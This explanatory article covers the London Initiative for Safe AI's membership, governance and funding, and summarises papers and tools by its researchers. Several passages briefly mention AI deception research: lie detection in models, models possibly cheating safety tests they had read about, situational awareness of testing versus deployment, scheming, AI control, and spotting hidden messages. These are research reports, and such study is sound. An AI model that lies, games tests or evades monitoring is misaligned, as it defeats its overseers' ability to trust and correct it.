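# Member organisations and independent researchers at the London Initiative for Safe AI

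## How LISA admits members and pays for their desks

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office in London for people working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The office opened in September 2023 and hosts small research organisations, startups, training courses and individual researchers. LISA also provides meals, meeting rooms, visiting speakers and help with visas. Its legal entity is a company, Safe AI London Ltd, which became a registered charity in January 2025.

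In a launch post in early 2024, LISA's founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that universities and existing organisations have few jobs for people who finish a relevant doctorate or a programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Some of these people carry on alone. The founders thought they get less done that way, because nobody nearby challenges their ideas or keeps up their motivation, but didn't estimate how much less. They therefore offered the office mostly to people who already had a mentor or collaborators, plus a few whose record was so strong that they would work well with new ones, rather than to everyone who had finished training and lacked a job.

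They also had founders of new organisations in mind. A researcher starting one has to find co-founders and first hires, which is hard without a large network, and often has to set up a legal entity before any funder can send money. Ordinary shared offices suit the work badly because some conversations are confidential and the person at the next desk can't help with a machine-learning library or quickly critique a new idea in interpretability, which is research that tries to explain what a trained AI model has learned and how it produces its outputs.

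Fox and colleagues also wanted a variety of research agendas, meaning lines of research that each have their own problem, methods and reasons for expecting the work to make AI safer. AI safety still has no agreed methods, and they thought the most useful agendas might not exist yet. They hosted many agendas to protect against picking badly, and expected some to fail.

They thought London was the right place for this because the large AI companies have offices there and many capable people cannot or will not move to the San Francisco Bay Area because of visas, partners or family.

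### The kinds of member

LISA began with four membership categories: Affiliate, Visiting, Resident and Organisation. A later version of its membership page lists two, Visiting and Organisation. In the table, the benefits for Affiliates and Residents come from the launch post, and those for Visiting and Organisation members come from the later page.

| Category | Who it suits | What it brings | Earlier scheme | Later scheme |
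| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliate | People who want the events and no desk | Talks, workshops and other events | Yes | No |
| Visiting | Individuals who mainly work elsewhere | Communal spaces, the Slack group, coworking space to reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Resident | Individuals who work from the office long term | A desk at any hour, a monitor, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, phone booths, help with immigration and housing | Yes | No |
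| Organisation | Bodies that join as a whole | Fixed desks and hot desks for staff, a private office if one is free, the right to run events and programmes | Yes | Yes |

Neither membership page is dated. Fox and colleagues still wrote about Residents and affiliates in early 2024, and the shorter list was online by December 2025, so the change happened between those dates.

The loss of the Affiliate category probably matters little, since LISA still runs events. Losing the Resident category matters more, because it was the obvious one for independent researchers, who work on grants or savings with no employer or university directing their research. LISA now describes Visiting membership both as the basic level for individuals who want to work at the centre and as a way for people with a main workplace elsewhere to come in occasionally. An independent researcher with no other workplace fits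 only the first description. The later scheme still includes "resident privileges", but for the staff of member organisations. On paper, the clearest route to a permanent desk is now through an organisation.

In practice, LISA may admit people more broadly than its categories suggest. In a job advertisement from early 2025, it said the people in its office included individual researchers with ties to more than 50 outside organisations and universities. Many of these were presumably externally affiliated researchers, who have a job or a university place elsewhere and do that work from LISA. On its 2026 events calendar, LISA still recognises people who hold membership "as individuals, organisations or programmes".

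People can also join LISA temporarily through a programme, which is a course or fellowship that brings a group to the office for a fixed period. Examples include ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs, and the extension phase of MATS. LISA has a separate page for organisations that want to run a programme there, and promises participants a full workstation with a 32-inch monitor, lunchtime talks, paper discussion groups and a weekly breakfast club. For a newcomer without publications, a programme is likely the easiest way to spend time in the building.

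LISA reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from a whole organisation, an individual member, a single employee of a member organisation or a single participant in a programme. An employee could therefore lose access to the office while their employer remains a member. The clause does not set out grounds for withdrawal or an appeal process.

### Who decides

Applicants start with a form on the membership page. In the early scheme, the Research Director (James Fox), the Operations Director (Mike Brozowski) and an advisory board of the heads of member organisations decided whom to admit. LISA explained this in a funding request on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek donors. At the time of the launch post, the advisory board consisted of Henry Sleight, Jessica Rumbelow, Marius Hobbhahn, Jamie Bernardi and Callum McDougall.

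LISA's general criteria for organisations and Residents were agreement with its mission, existing research competence, and cultural fit. It would "predominantly" take Residents who had a track record of good AI safety research or, failing that, a convincing reference, and who also showed humility and curiosity in their thinking. LISA asked MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers for advice and references. It also planned to keep evaluating Residents after they arrived, to check that the office was still the best place for their work.

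Policy researchers could apply too. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the launch post approved of what they took to be a 70/30 split between technical and non-technical members, but thought LISA might need more non-technical members if it wanted to reach policymakers. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues replied that LISA had no rigid split and would judge each application by its published criteria. They expected many applications from researchers making short visits from the United States or Europe, and from experts in Britain who wanted a desk once or twice a week.

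Outsiders can check an applicant's publication record, but not cultural fit or humility. The make-up of the board matters for those two criteria because its members were judging applicants to their own office. There is a good case for this arrangement, since the heads of research organisations can tell strong work from weak and have to share an office with the people they admit. But they also hire from the same small pool as the applicants and apply to the same few funders, and people tend to favour work that resembles their own. Fox and colleagues named groupthink as a danger, and their remedy was to admit open-minded people with a range of agendas. That remedy relied on the judgement of board members who might themselves be prone to groupthink.

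The founders' ties to MATS also gave its graduates an advantage. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, both unpaid directors of LISA, also directed MATS. Brozowski had managed its business operations in London, and Joe Murray, who ran the office day to day, had also worked at MATS. The people reading a MATS graduate's application therefore knew the programme and could ring the applicant's mentor. An equally good researcher from outside that network had to rely on a supervisor or employer whom LISA might never have met.

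LISA's governance changed in 2024 and 2025. The company dates from 19 June 2023 and adopted new articles of association on 25 July 2024, according to its Charity Commission register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Fox, Brozowski and Smith resigned as directors the same day, according to Endole's company data page, *Safe Ai London Ltd*. Fox and Brozowski kept their staff jobs. The timing fits English charity law, under which trustees normally serve unpaid, so salaried staff usually leave the board before a company becomes a charity. This does not explain Smith's resignation, because Smith's seat was already unpaid. The company was registered as a charity on 14 January 2025.

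The charity's legal purposes are to advance education in AI safety for the public benefit, including through research, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI. LISA's early mission was to support and empower individual researchers and small organisations. In a later strategy summary, LISA describes its mission in terms closer to the legal purposes, as advancing AI safety for the public benefit by supporting education and research. The older wording still appears on the 2026 events calendar, so LISA probably made the change more because of charity law than because of a new view of whom the office is for.

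A few weeks after registration, LISA advertised for a chief executive, at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, to lead a staff of five and report to the trustees. The duties included coordinating admissions for new members and organisations. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the field, wondered who had been running LISA until then. LISA replied that it had never had a chief executive and that Fox and Brozowski led it together.

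Coordinating admissions is a smaller power than deciding them, and the advertisement doesn't mention the advisory board. Member heads may well still give their opinion on applicants, but the people who carry legal responsibility have certainly changed. The trustees first listed at registration were Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister, as chair, with David Norman, Andrew Sutton, Ryan Kidd and Adam Gleave. A sixth, Connor Campbell, joined on 19 March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Kidd's link to MATS preserves one of the old ties, since the MATS extension is among the programmes that use the office. Gleave comes from FAR AI, a safety research organisation that LISA named early on as a partner. The board is more independent of the tenants than the old advisory board was, but not wholly separate from them.

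### What a desk costs

LISA lets a limited number of short-term visitors work from the office for free. Long-term residents pay rates that vary with their circumstances. Fox and colleagues published no price list, and they invited people who could not pay to get in touch anyway because they did not want cost to keep out leading researchers.

The early funding request gives a better idea of the real cost. LISA asked donors for one of three annual budgets:

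- $1.22 million for staff wages and minimal office functions, in an office with room for 120 researchers.
- $2.28 million for all of that plus subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations.
- $3.74 million for all of that plus LISA's own research fellowships.

The basic budget works out at about $10,200 per place per year. The subsidy adds $1.06 million, which brings the average to $19,000 across all 120 places. LISA meant the subsidy for individuals and new organisations, so it would not be spread evenly. The way LISA divided the budget also suggests that, with only the basic budget, members would have had to pay much of the cost of their own space.

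The last step adds $1.46 million, which LISA explained as ten fellows at roughly $100,000 each. That accounts for about $1 million. The other $460,000 might be employment costs or extra staff to supervise the fellows, but LISA gave no breakdown in the request and only offered to send details to anyone who asked.

For its first six months, LISA relied on money from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and Lightspeed Grants, a short-lived fund backed mainly by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The size of the Lightspeed grant is uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) list of Lightspeed's awards doesn't name LISA but includes $282,300 for "MATS London Ltd". Safe AI London Ltd changed its name in October 2023, and two of its founders ran MATS, so this may well be the same company, though that is a guess.

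Open Philanthropy's support is much better documented:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | £640,000 ($821,248) over two years | London coworking space |
| July 2024 | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |
| No date given | $237,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy made the first of these grants in November 2023, specifically for the office. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* dates the second to July 2024; Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* describes the March 2025 grant, the largest of the four. The undated $237,000 came from a different Open Philanthropy budget, the one for risks from advanced AI. No later grant has come to light.

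Over LISA's first few years, the four grants from its main funder came to about $3.44 million, less than the $3.74 million LISA had requested for a single year of its full plan.

The grants look more adequate against the smaller budgets. The first, £320,000 a year, would have paid for about a third of the basic budget. Adding the July 2024 grant, if it was for one year, brings the total to £883,600, or about $1.12 million at the exchange rate LISA used, just short of the basic budget of $1.22 million. The March 2025 grant, if it was also for one year, lies between the basic and subsidised budgets. Open Philanthropy does not state the period for either general grant, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the funder was paying for roughly the staff and a working office, and that subsidised desks depended on what else LISA could raise or charge.

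The company's accounts are consistent with a tight budget, at least on 30 June 2024. Endole gives total assets of £517,020 on that date, liabilities of about £214,000 and net assets of £303,040. Cash in the bank was only about £25,800, enough to cover the basic budget of roughly £80,000 a month for about ten days. The shortage was probably less alarming than it sounds, because the July grant was about to arrive and the other assets could include money that funders already owed, or a deposit on premises. The next accounts, for the year to June 2025, were due by 31 March 2026 and would give a much better picture of the charity after its largest grant.

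Endole has no turnover figure for LISA, so it is unclear how much of the cost members pay. In its 2025 job advertisement, LISA wanted its new chief executive to widen the donor base and develop revenue streams, which suggests that desk fees may not have comfortably covered its costs.

It is also unclear whether two services in the early plans ever started. One was the LISA Research Fellowship, a year's funding for people who had already done strong safety research. Fellows were to meet the Research Director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months. The other was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established body receives and manages grants for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Fox and colleagues listed it as "upcoming", together with a service for employing people on behalf of others. A year later LISA described the coworking space as its primary project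 and mentioned neither the fellowship nor fiscal sponsorship in the advertisement. Because funding never approached the level of the full plan, the fellowships most likely did not begin on the scale proposed. Fiscal sponsorship is cheaper to run, so the lack of funding is only weak evidence about whether it started.

### Whether London needed it

Fox and colleagues expected some readers to object that if a few researchers produce most of the value in AI safety, those few should easily get jobs at AI companies, leaving LISA with the rest. They answered that they count it as a success when a company hires a resident, and that companies do not support many of the agendas worth pursuing. Treating those hires as successes is fair, but it makes the office harder to judge, because a researcher who stays and one who leaves for a company both count as good results.

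The other doubt was that a small charity might be redundant, because the British government had set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) within months of LISA's opening. Fox and colleagues called this a misconception. They wrote that AISI concentrates on evaluating the most advanced AI models, whereas LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They added that Apollo Research, a LISA member that tests models for dangerous behaviour, was already a partner of AISI, and that researchers benefit from having several places to choose from.

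The part about fundamental research is out of date, because AISI now funds such research through a programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and supported 60 projects, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI also has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about fifty times LISA's biggest grant.

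A better defence of LISA is that it meets a different need from AISI's fund, which pays for people, time and computing power. A grant winner in London who has no university still needs somewhere to work, and would still gain from having colleagues nearby. But AISI does weaken the case for LISA on employment. The founders' argument began with trained people who could not find jobs, and AISI has become a large employer of those people. By early 2024 it had already hired some of LISA's residents. As such jobs become more common, fewer researchers need a desk while they look for one. Small organisations with staff to house would need the office just as much as before.

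## Individual researchers and what they work on

LISA divides the individuals in its office into independent and externally affiliated researchers. The office probably matters more to independents, who may have no other colleagues. Someone with a supervisor or a team elsewhere mainly gains a place to work in London near people in the same field.

In its early funding request, LISA named the outside bodies whose researchers worked remotely from its office. The academic ones were Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial College London and MILA, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. The others were the AI companies Anthropic and Conjecture, the AI security firm Lakera, the forecasting website Metaculus, and PIBBSS, a non-profit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. LISA also listed "several funded Independent researchers" without naming them. It gave no headcounts, so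 a listed university may have had only one doctoral student there. Researchers can also work from LISA without any agreement between it and their employers, so the list is not evidence of institutional partnerships.

### How individuals get a desk

Individual researchers can apply directly to LISA as Visiting Members, the only category for individuals in its *Membership overview*. Otherwise, they come through programmes, which usually provide a mentor or some funding as well as a desk.

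The MATS extension lets people who have finished the main MATS programme continue their projects. According to LISA, some people in its former Resident Member category did their research as part of the extension.

Pivotal runs a nine-week, full-time fellowship with desks and meals at LISA. Fellows receive a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, help with housing and travel, and at least £2,500 for computing. Most write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. Past fellows range from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. About 70% of recent fellows went on to fully funded extensions of up to six months, though it is unclear whether everyone on an extension keeps their desk at LISA.

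PIBBSS and Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical work on alignment, announced a third programme, a six-week residency at LISA from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was for people with a doctorate or similar research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and offered $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Each participant would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. The programme was therefore meant to produce new independent researchers and research groups more than finished papers.

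PIBBSS and Iliad ran their own application process for this six-week residency. A place on it was separate from Resident Membership of LISA, a category that LISA had already dropped.

### The research agendas

LISA credits its Residents with helping to develop six "new AI safety agendas" during the MATS extension, but doesn't define them:

- Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to interpret.
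- Conditioning predictive models means taking a model that predicts text and choosing its input so that the likeliest continuation is both useful and safe, such as the work of a careful human scientist.
- Developmental interpretability is the study of how structures form inside a model during training, in the hope of noticing dangerous ones as they appear.
- Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, together with an ability to recognise whether it is in testing or in real use.
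- Natural abstractions are high-level concepts that very different minds might all arrive at, which would make human concepts easier to find inside an AI system.
- Causal foundations are attempts to define ideas such as agency, intention and incentive exactly, using diagrams of cause and effect.

"Helped develop" is easier to defend than "new", because work on sparse autoencoders, for example, had begun before the office opened, and the underlying mathematics dates from the 1990s. The causal agenda also had a supporter in LISA's management, since James Fox wrote his doctorate on causality and game theory.

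Some of these interests have lasted. The PIBBSS project list for 2026 includes causality, abstractions and training dynamics, which are close to three of the six interests. Situational awareness has become a field with its own tests. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes one of them, a 2024 benchmark of more than 13,000 questions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain what the model does by studying individual neurons. A possible reason is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity, with some overlap between directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried to recover those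 directions.

They mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. At each point in a text, a layer of these models passes on a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers, which can be called x. The autoencoder converts x into a list of coefficients c, one for each candidate feature, and sets any negative ones to zero. It then builds a reconstruction, x̂, by adding up the feature directions in proportion to their coefficients. Training minimises

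‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. α sets the balance between the two. If training works, only a few features are active at any point. A run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so researchers without a large company's backing could do this work.

Cunningham and colleagues then needed a way to judge thousands of features without reading examples of each. They had GPT-4 describe a feature from passages where it was active, and had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They compared 150 features from each method. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored well above the model's own dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical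 methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. The model had to complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" after a sentence that mentioned Alice and Bob. The researchers copied in feature values from a version of the text with a different name in place of Bob, and measured how far the output moved towards the answer for that version. To get the same effect, they needed to change fewer autoencoder features than components from principal component analysis, a standard method.

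The reconstructions lost a lot of information, though. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Other researchers later applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but the evidence that it finds the right features has weakened. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested it on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active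 features, recovered 43%.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design found only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. So a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed one part at, or close to, random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

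This weakens the 2023 results, because Cunningham and colleagues relied on a similar interpretability score. They compared their features with random directions, but the 2026 comparison is tougher because the rest of the restricted autoencoder could still learn. The 2026 results don't show that the 2023 features were meaningless. The artificial test left out the 2023 design, and the main 2023 interpretability comparison used dictionaries only twice as large as the model's own list of numbers, rather than 32 times as large. The smaller size makes the true features easier to recover.

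Researchers are still finding uses for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites attempts to remove knowledge from models and to change when they refuse requests.

### The Reversal Curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

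The researchers invented celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington, so that no model could already know the facts. In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further set gave facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers trained GPT-3 on all three sets, then asked it questions in both directions about the facts it had seen in only one order.

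| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is partly a product of the scoring method, because an exact match is harder to achieve for a description than for a name. The scoring method does not explain the low reverse scores. The model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the answer. Changing the size of the model, switching to Llama and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was in how they learned from training text.

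Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treated this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and the model might have been avoiding personal information. Llama models without the training that might cause such avoidance showed the same pattern.

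Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the training objective is one cause. GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. The original 2023 finding therefore applies to models that learn text in the usual left-to-right way, not to all language models.

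### How far LISA can claim the papers

LISA listed both papers among five by "authors primarily working from the LISA offices". The other three are also technical:

- McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained 76.9% of the effect of one component of GPT-2 Small, which mainly stops the model from wrongly repeating earlier words.
- Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, detected lies by asking a model unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards, though some models and settings needed a different threshold for calling an answer a lie.
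- Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed that models trained only on descriptions of fictional chatbots could imitate them without any examples, a skill that might one day help a model to cheat on a safety test it had read about.

The dates and affiliations are a simple check on LISA's claim.

| Paper | Appeared | Authors' stated affiliations | Thanks LISA? |
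| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berglund and colleagues, *Taken out of context* | September 2023 | Vanderbilt, New York University, Sussex, Oxford, Apollo Research, OpenAI, UK Foundation Model Taskforce, independent | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on sparse autoencoders | 15 September 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | No |
| Berglund and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse* | September 2023 | Vanderbilt, New York University, Sussex, Oxford, Apollo Research, UK AI Safety Institute, independent | No |
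| Pacchiardi and colleagues, *How to Catch an AI Liar* | September 2023 | Oxford, Cambridge, Yale, independent | No |
| McDougall and colleagues, *Copy Suppression* | 6 October 2023 | Google DeepMind, University of Texas at Austin, independent | Yes |

Four of the five came out in the month LISA opened. Research like this normally takes months, so the authors must have done most of it before the office opened. The timing is especially clear for the Reversal Curse, because Berglund and colleagues had already reported the effect in *Taken out of context*, which cites their August manuscript.

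*Copy Suppression* is the best example of work linked to LISA, since McDougall and Conmy thank LISA for working space. But McDougall also sat on LISA's advisory board, and *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, describes the project as part of the 2023 SERI MATS programme (an earlier name for MATS).

MATS has a better claim to this work than LISA. *Copy Suppression*, *Taken out of context* and the sparse autoencoder paper all credit MATS in their acknowledgements. MATS and LISA shared founders and staff, so some authors may have known LISA's team in London before the office opened. That would give the team good reason to feel connected to the papers, but it would not be evidence that the work was done at the new office.

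The five papers also come from fewer than five groups. *The Reversal Curse* has seven authors, all of whom worked on *Taken out of context*. One of them, Owain Evans of Oxford, also co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar*.

LISA's wording may still be accurate, because it describes where authors worked, not where they did this research. Three of the papers have an author from Apollo Research, which was a LISA member. *How to Catch an AI Liar* has the weakest visible link to LISA, because it lists no member organisation among its affiliations and does not thank LISA.

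The five papers are better evidence that LISA attracted capable people early on than that it made them more productive. Even if an author had worked at LISA from start to finish, they might have written the same paper at home or in a university. Comparing LISA's researchers with similar applicants who did not get a desk would be a fairer test of the office's effect on productivity.

### Technical and governance research now

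The programmes that use the office now cover more topics than those papers. Pivotal takes fellows in technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the risks where AI and biology overlap. Its technical projects include interpretability and the study of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Its governance projects include strategies for middle-sized countries and the effect of superintelligent AI on the balance of power between states. Others fall between the two, such as designing legal tests for AI systems. The mentors work for organisations such as Google DeepMind, AISI and the research institute GovAI, and may not have desks at LISA.

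The PIBBSS residency was almost entirely mathematical, though its project list included social choice and voting. Recent events on LISA's calendar include a talk on automating research into AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they try to misbehave) and a hackathon on explaining AI risk to a wider audience.

The programmes' offerings and plans suggest that individual research at LISA still leans technical, with Pivotal probably accounting for much of the governance work. They are a rough guide to what researchers there actually do, and the mix may change every few months as one group of fellows replaces another.

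## Leap Labs and the startups formed at the office

Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs) is the best-documented small company at LISA. Its chief executive, Jessica Rumbelow, sat on LISA's first advisory board. The company is older than the office and grew out of work that Rumbelow did with Matthew Watkins at MATS in early 2023.

### Glitch tokens

Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or strings of symbols. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a set of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

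In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) searched for the input that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. They adjusted the embeddings of a starting input step by step to raise the probability of that output, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens. The resulting prompts didn't read like normal text, but they gave an idea of what the model associated with a word.

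The method depends on related tokens lying close together, so they checked this by sorting the tokens into clusters. Strange strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", repeatedly appeared nearest the cluster centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two, it answered "distribute" and "182". GPT-3 responded to others with evasions, nonsense spellings and insults.

Rumbelow and Watkins then had GPT-3 try to repeat every one of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were only fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird".

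They suspected a mismatch between the text OpenAI used to choose the tokens and the text it used to train the models. Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* found a likely source for several of the names, a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens of thousands of times or more, often enough for their usernames to become tokens, but OpenAI probably filtered out most of those comments before training. The models would have had almost no text from which to learn what the tokens meant.

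ChatGPT stopped misbehaving on these tokens within weeks, but by May 2024 other researchers had seen glitch tokens in a variety of models. That month, *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, presented a way to detect them automatically, using the tokenizer, the model's weights and its responses to prompts.

### The interpretability engine

Leap Laboratories credits the interest in glitch tokens with helping Rumbelow raise money and found the company with Jugal Patel in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave it $230,000 for interpretability research, mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser. Rumbelow also received $195,000 in seed funding on 14 April 2023, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. The fund's team made that grant through the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds AI safety work. The two grants total $425,000, which is enough to start a small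 team but not to train large models.

In its launch post, Leap Labs announced a "universal interpretability engine". A user would supply a trained model, ideally with its training data or a representative sample, and get back a human-readable account of what the model had learned. For a model trained to recognise goldfish, for example, a good account would show whether it had learned to recognise the fish or only the water around them.

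The engine was to be model-agnostic, with methods that would depend as little as possible on a model's design or the type of data it handles. Much interpretability research relies on the internal structure of one kind of network, and may need redoing when companies change the design. Leap wanted methods that would still work on "next year's models", give the same answer whatever random numbers they started from, and have settings chosen for theoretical reasons rather than because the output looked sensible.

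A method that gains generality by ignoring a model's internals can show which inputs matter, but not how the model processes them. Model-agnostic methods also vary in how much access they need. The prompt-generation method would work on many language models, but only if the user could read and adjust their embeddings, which companies like OpenAI don't allow for their best models.

Leap was a for-profit company incorporated in the United States, and it invited both investors and donors in its launch post. Rumbelow told a reader that the company would probably sell access to the engine over the internet, with free or subsidised use for some researchers. It might instead publish the code and charge for a hosted version. Leap also hoped that regulators would base audits on its methods, and that every leading AI company would eventually build a safety-focused version of the engine into its development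 process.

### The capabilities objection

In its launch post, Leap said it wanted to slow down potentially dangerous general-purpose systems by exposing their failures in public, and to speed up narrow systems that could help science. It called the scientific work "an important side quest".

A reader objected that research described in this way could look like safety work while making AI more capable. Rumbelow accepted that anyone who understands a model better may learn how to improve it, but thought the safety benefit was larger. Rumbelow expected most improvements to apply only to the model being studied, such as adding more varied data after finding that it is biased on some subject.

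Another reader questioned the scientific aim itself, arguing that basic insights into deep learning serve capabilities as well as safety and could turn out very well or very badly. The reader called it "possible safety washing", but admitted that the criticism applied to a lot of alignment research, including their own. They also knew of hardly any cases where interpretability had taught scientists something useful about their subject.

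Rumbelow replied that Leap would use its tools for discovery only with narrow systems, which learn from one kind of data, and would not build powerful general ones. A narrow system can find patterns in a dataset too large for people to take in, and interpretability can then turn those patterns into something a scientist can read. Rumbelow gave three examples, including DeepMind's work with mathematicians. The reader was mostly satisfied and said narrow systems were not a worry in themselves, though the methods developed for them might be.

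Rumbelow's answer is good on the question of harm, because a network that predicts how roots grow is very unlikely to become dangerous. But it doesn't establish that explaining such a network makes advanced AI any safer. For that, Leap would have to apply the same methods to general-purpose models, or sell those methods to the companies that build such models. This mattered more as the company came to depend more on the scientific work.

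### PIZZA

Leap did release one tool for general-purpose models. PIZZA is a free library that estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to a language model's answer. Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, because its explanation is just another piece of generated text and may not match the real cause. In Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, the team described a more direct approach:

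1. Record the model's answer to the original prompt.
2. Remove or replace one token, word or group of words.
3. Measure how far the change alters the answer's probability or its meaning.
4. Repeat for the rest of the prompt, and give the highest scores to the parts whose removal changes the answer most.

In the team's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John then comes into the room. The team asked GPT-3.5 for a one-word answer to what John thinks is in the box, and it got this wrong. "Apple" scored 0.36, and "word", from the request for a one-word answer, scored 0.31. Each piece of "pencils", the only clue John would have, scored 0.09. The team changed the request and got a better answer.

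The team wrote that the request had mattered more than the contents of the box. That doesn't quite match their own scores, since "apple" scored highest, but the low scores for the label do suggest what went wrong. The team found the fix without seeing inside the model.

Testing every token separately takes about as many runs of the model as the prompt has tokens. To reduce this, PIZZA can start with large overlapping chunks and divide only those that matter, which saves many runs when a long prompt has a few important words. With closed models like ChatGPT, it has to use GPT-2's tokenizer as a substitute, and the team warned that this could hide important details.

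The team suggested a possible safety use for future research, which was to learn the usual pattern of scores and then look for unusual ones when a model lies, makes things up or hides a message in ordinary text. They had no results to report. They also pointed out that PIZZA's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows the true importance of each word. By then Leap was introducing itself as a company that used interpretability to speed up scientific discovery, which had started as a side project.

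### The Discovery Engine

In *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, Rumbelow (2025) explained the reasons for concentrating on data. Scientists normally think of a hypothesis and then test it, so they miss patterns that nobody thought to look for. AI tools that search published papers don't fix this, since many papers are wrong and the tools add more errors. Rumbelow thought a model trained directly on measurements would avoid both problems if the measurements were good.

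The resulting system takes a table of data and an outcome of interest, and works roughly as follows:

1. It trains a neural network from scratch to predict the outcome from the other columns. A network that had already learned from other data might bring in patterns that this dataset doesn't contain.
2. Leap's interpretability algorithms search the trained network for the combinations of conditions it relies on.
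3. The system puts each combination into a form that a scientist can read, with some context.

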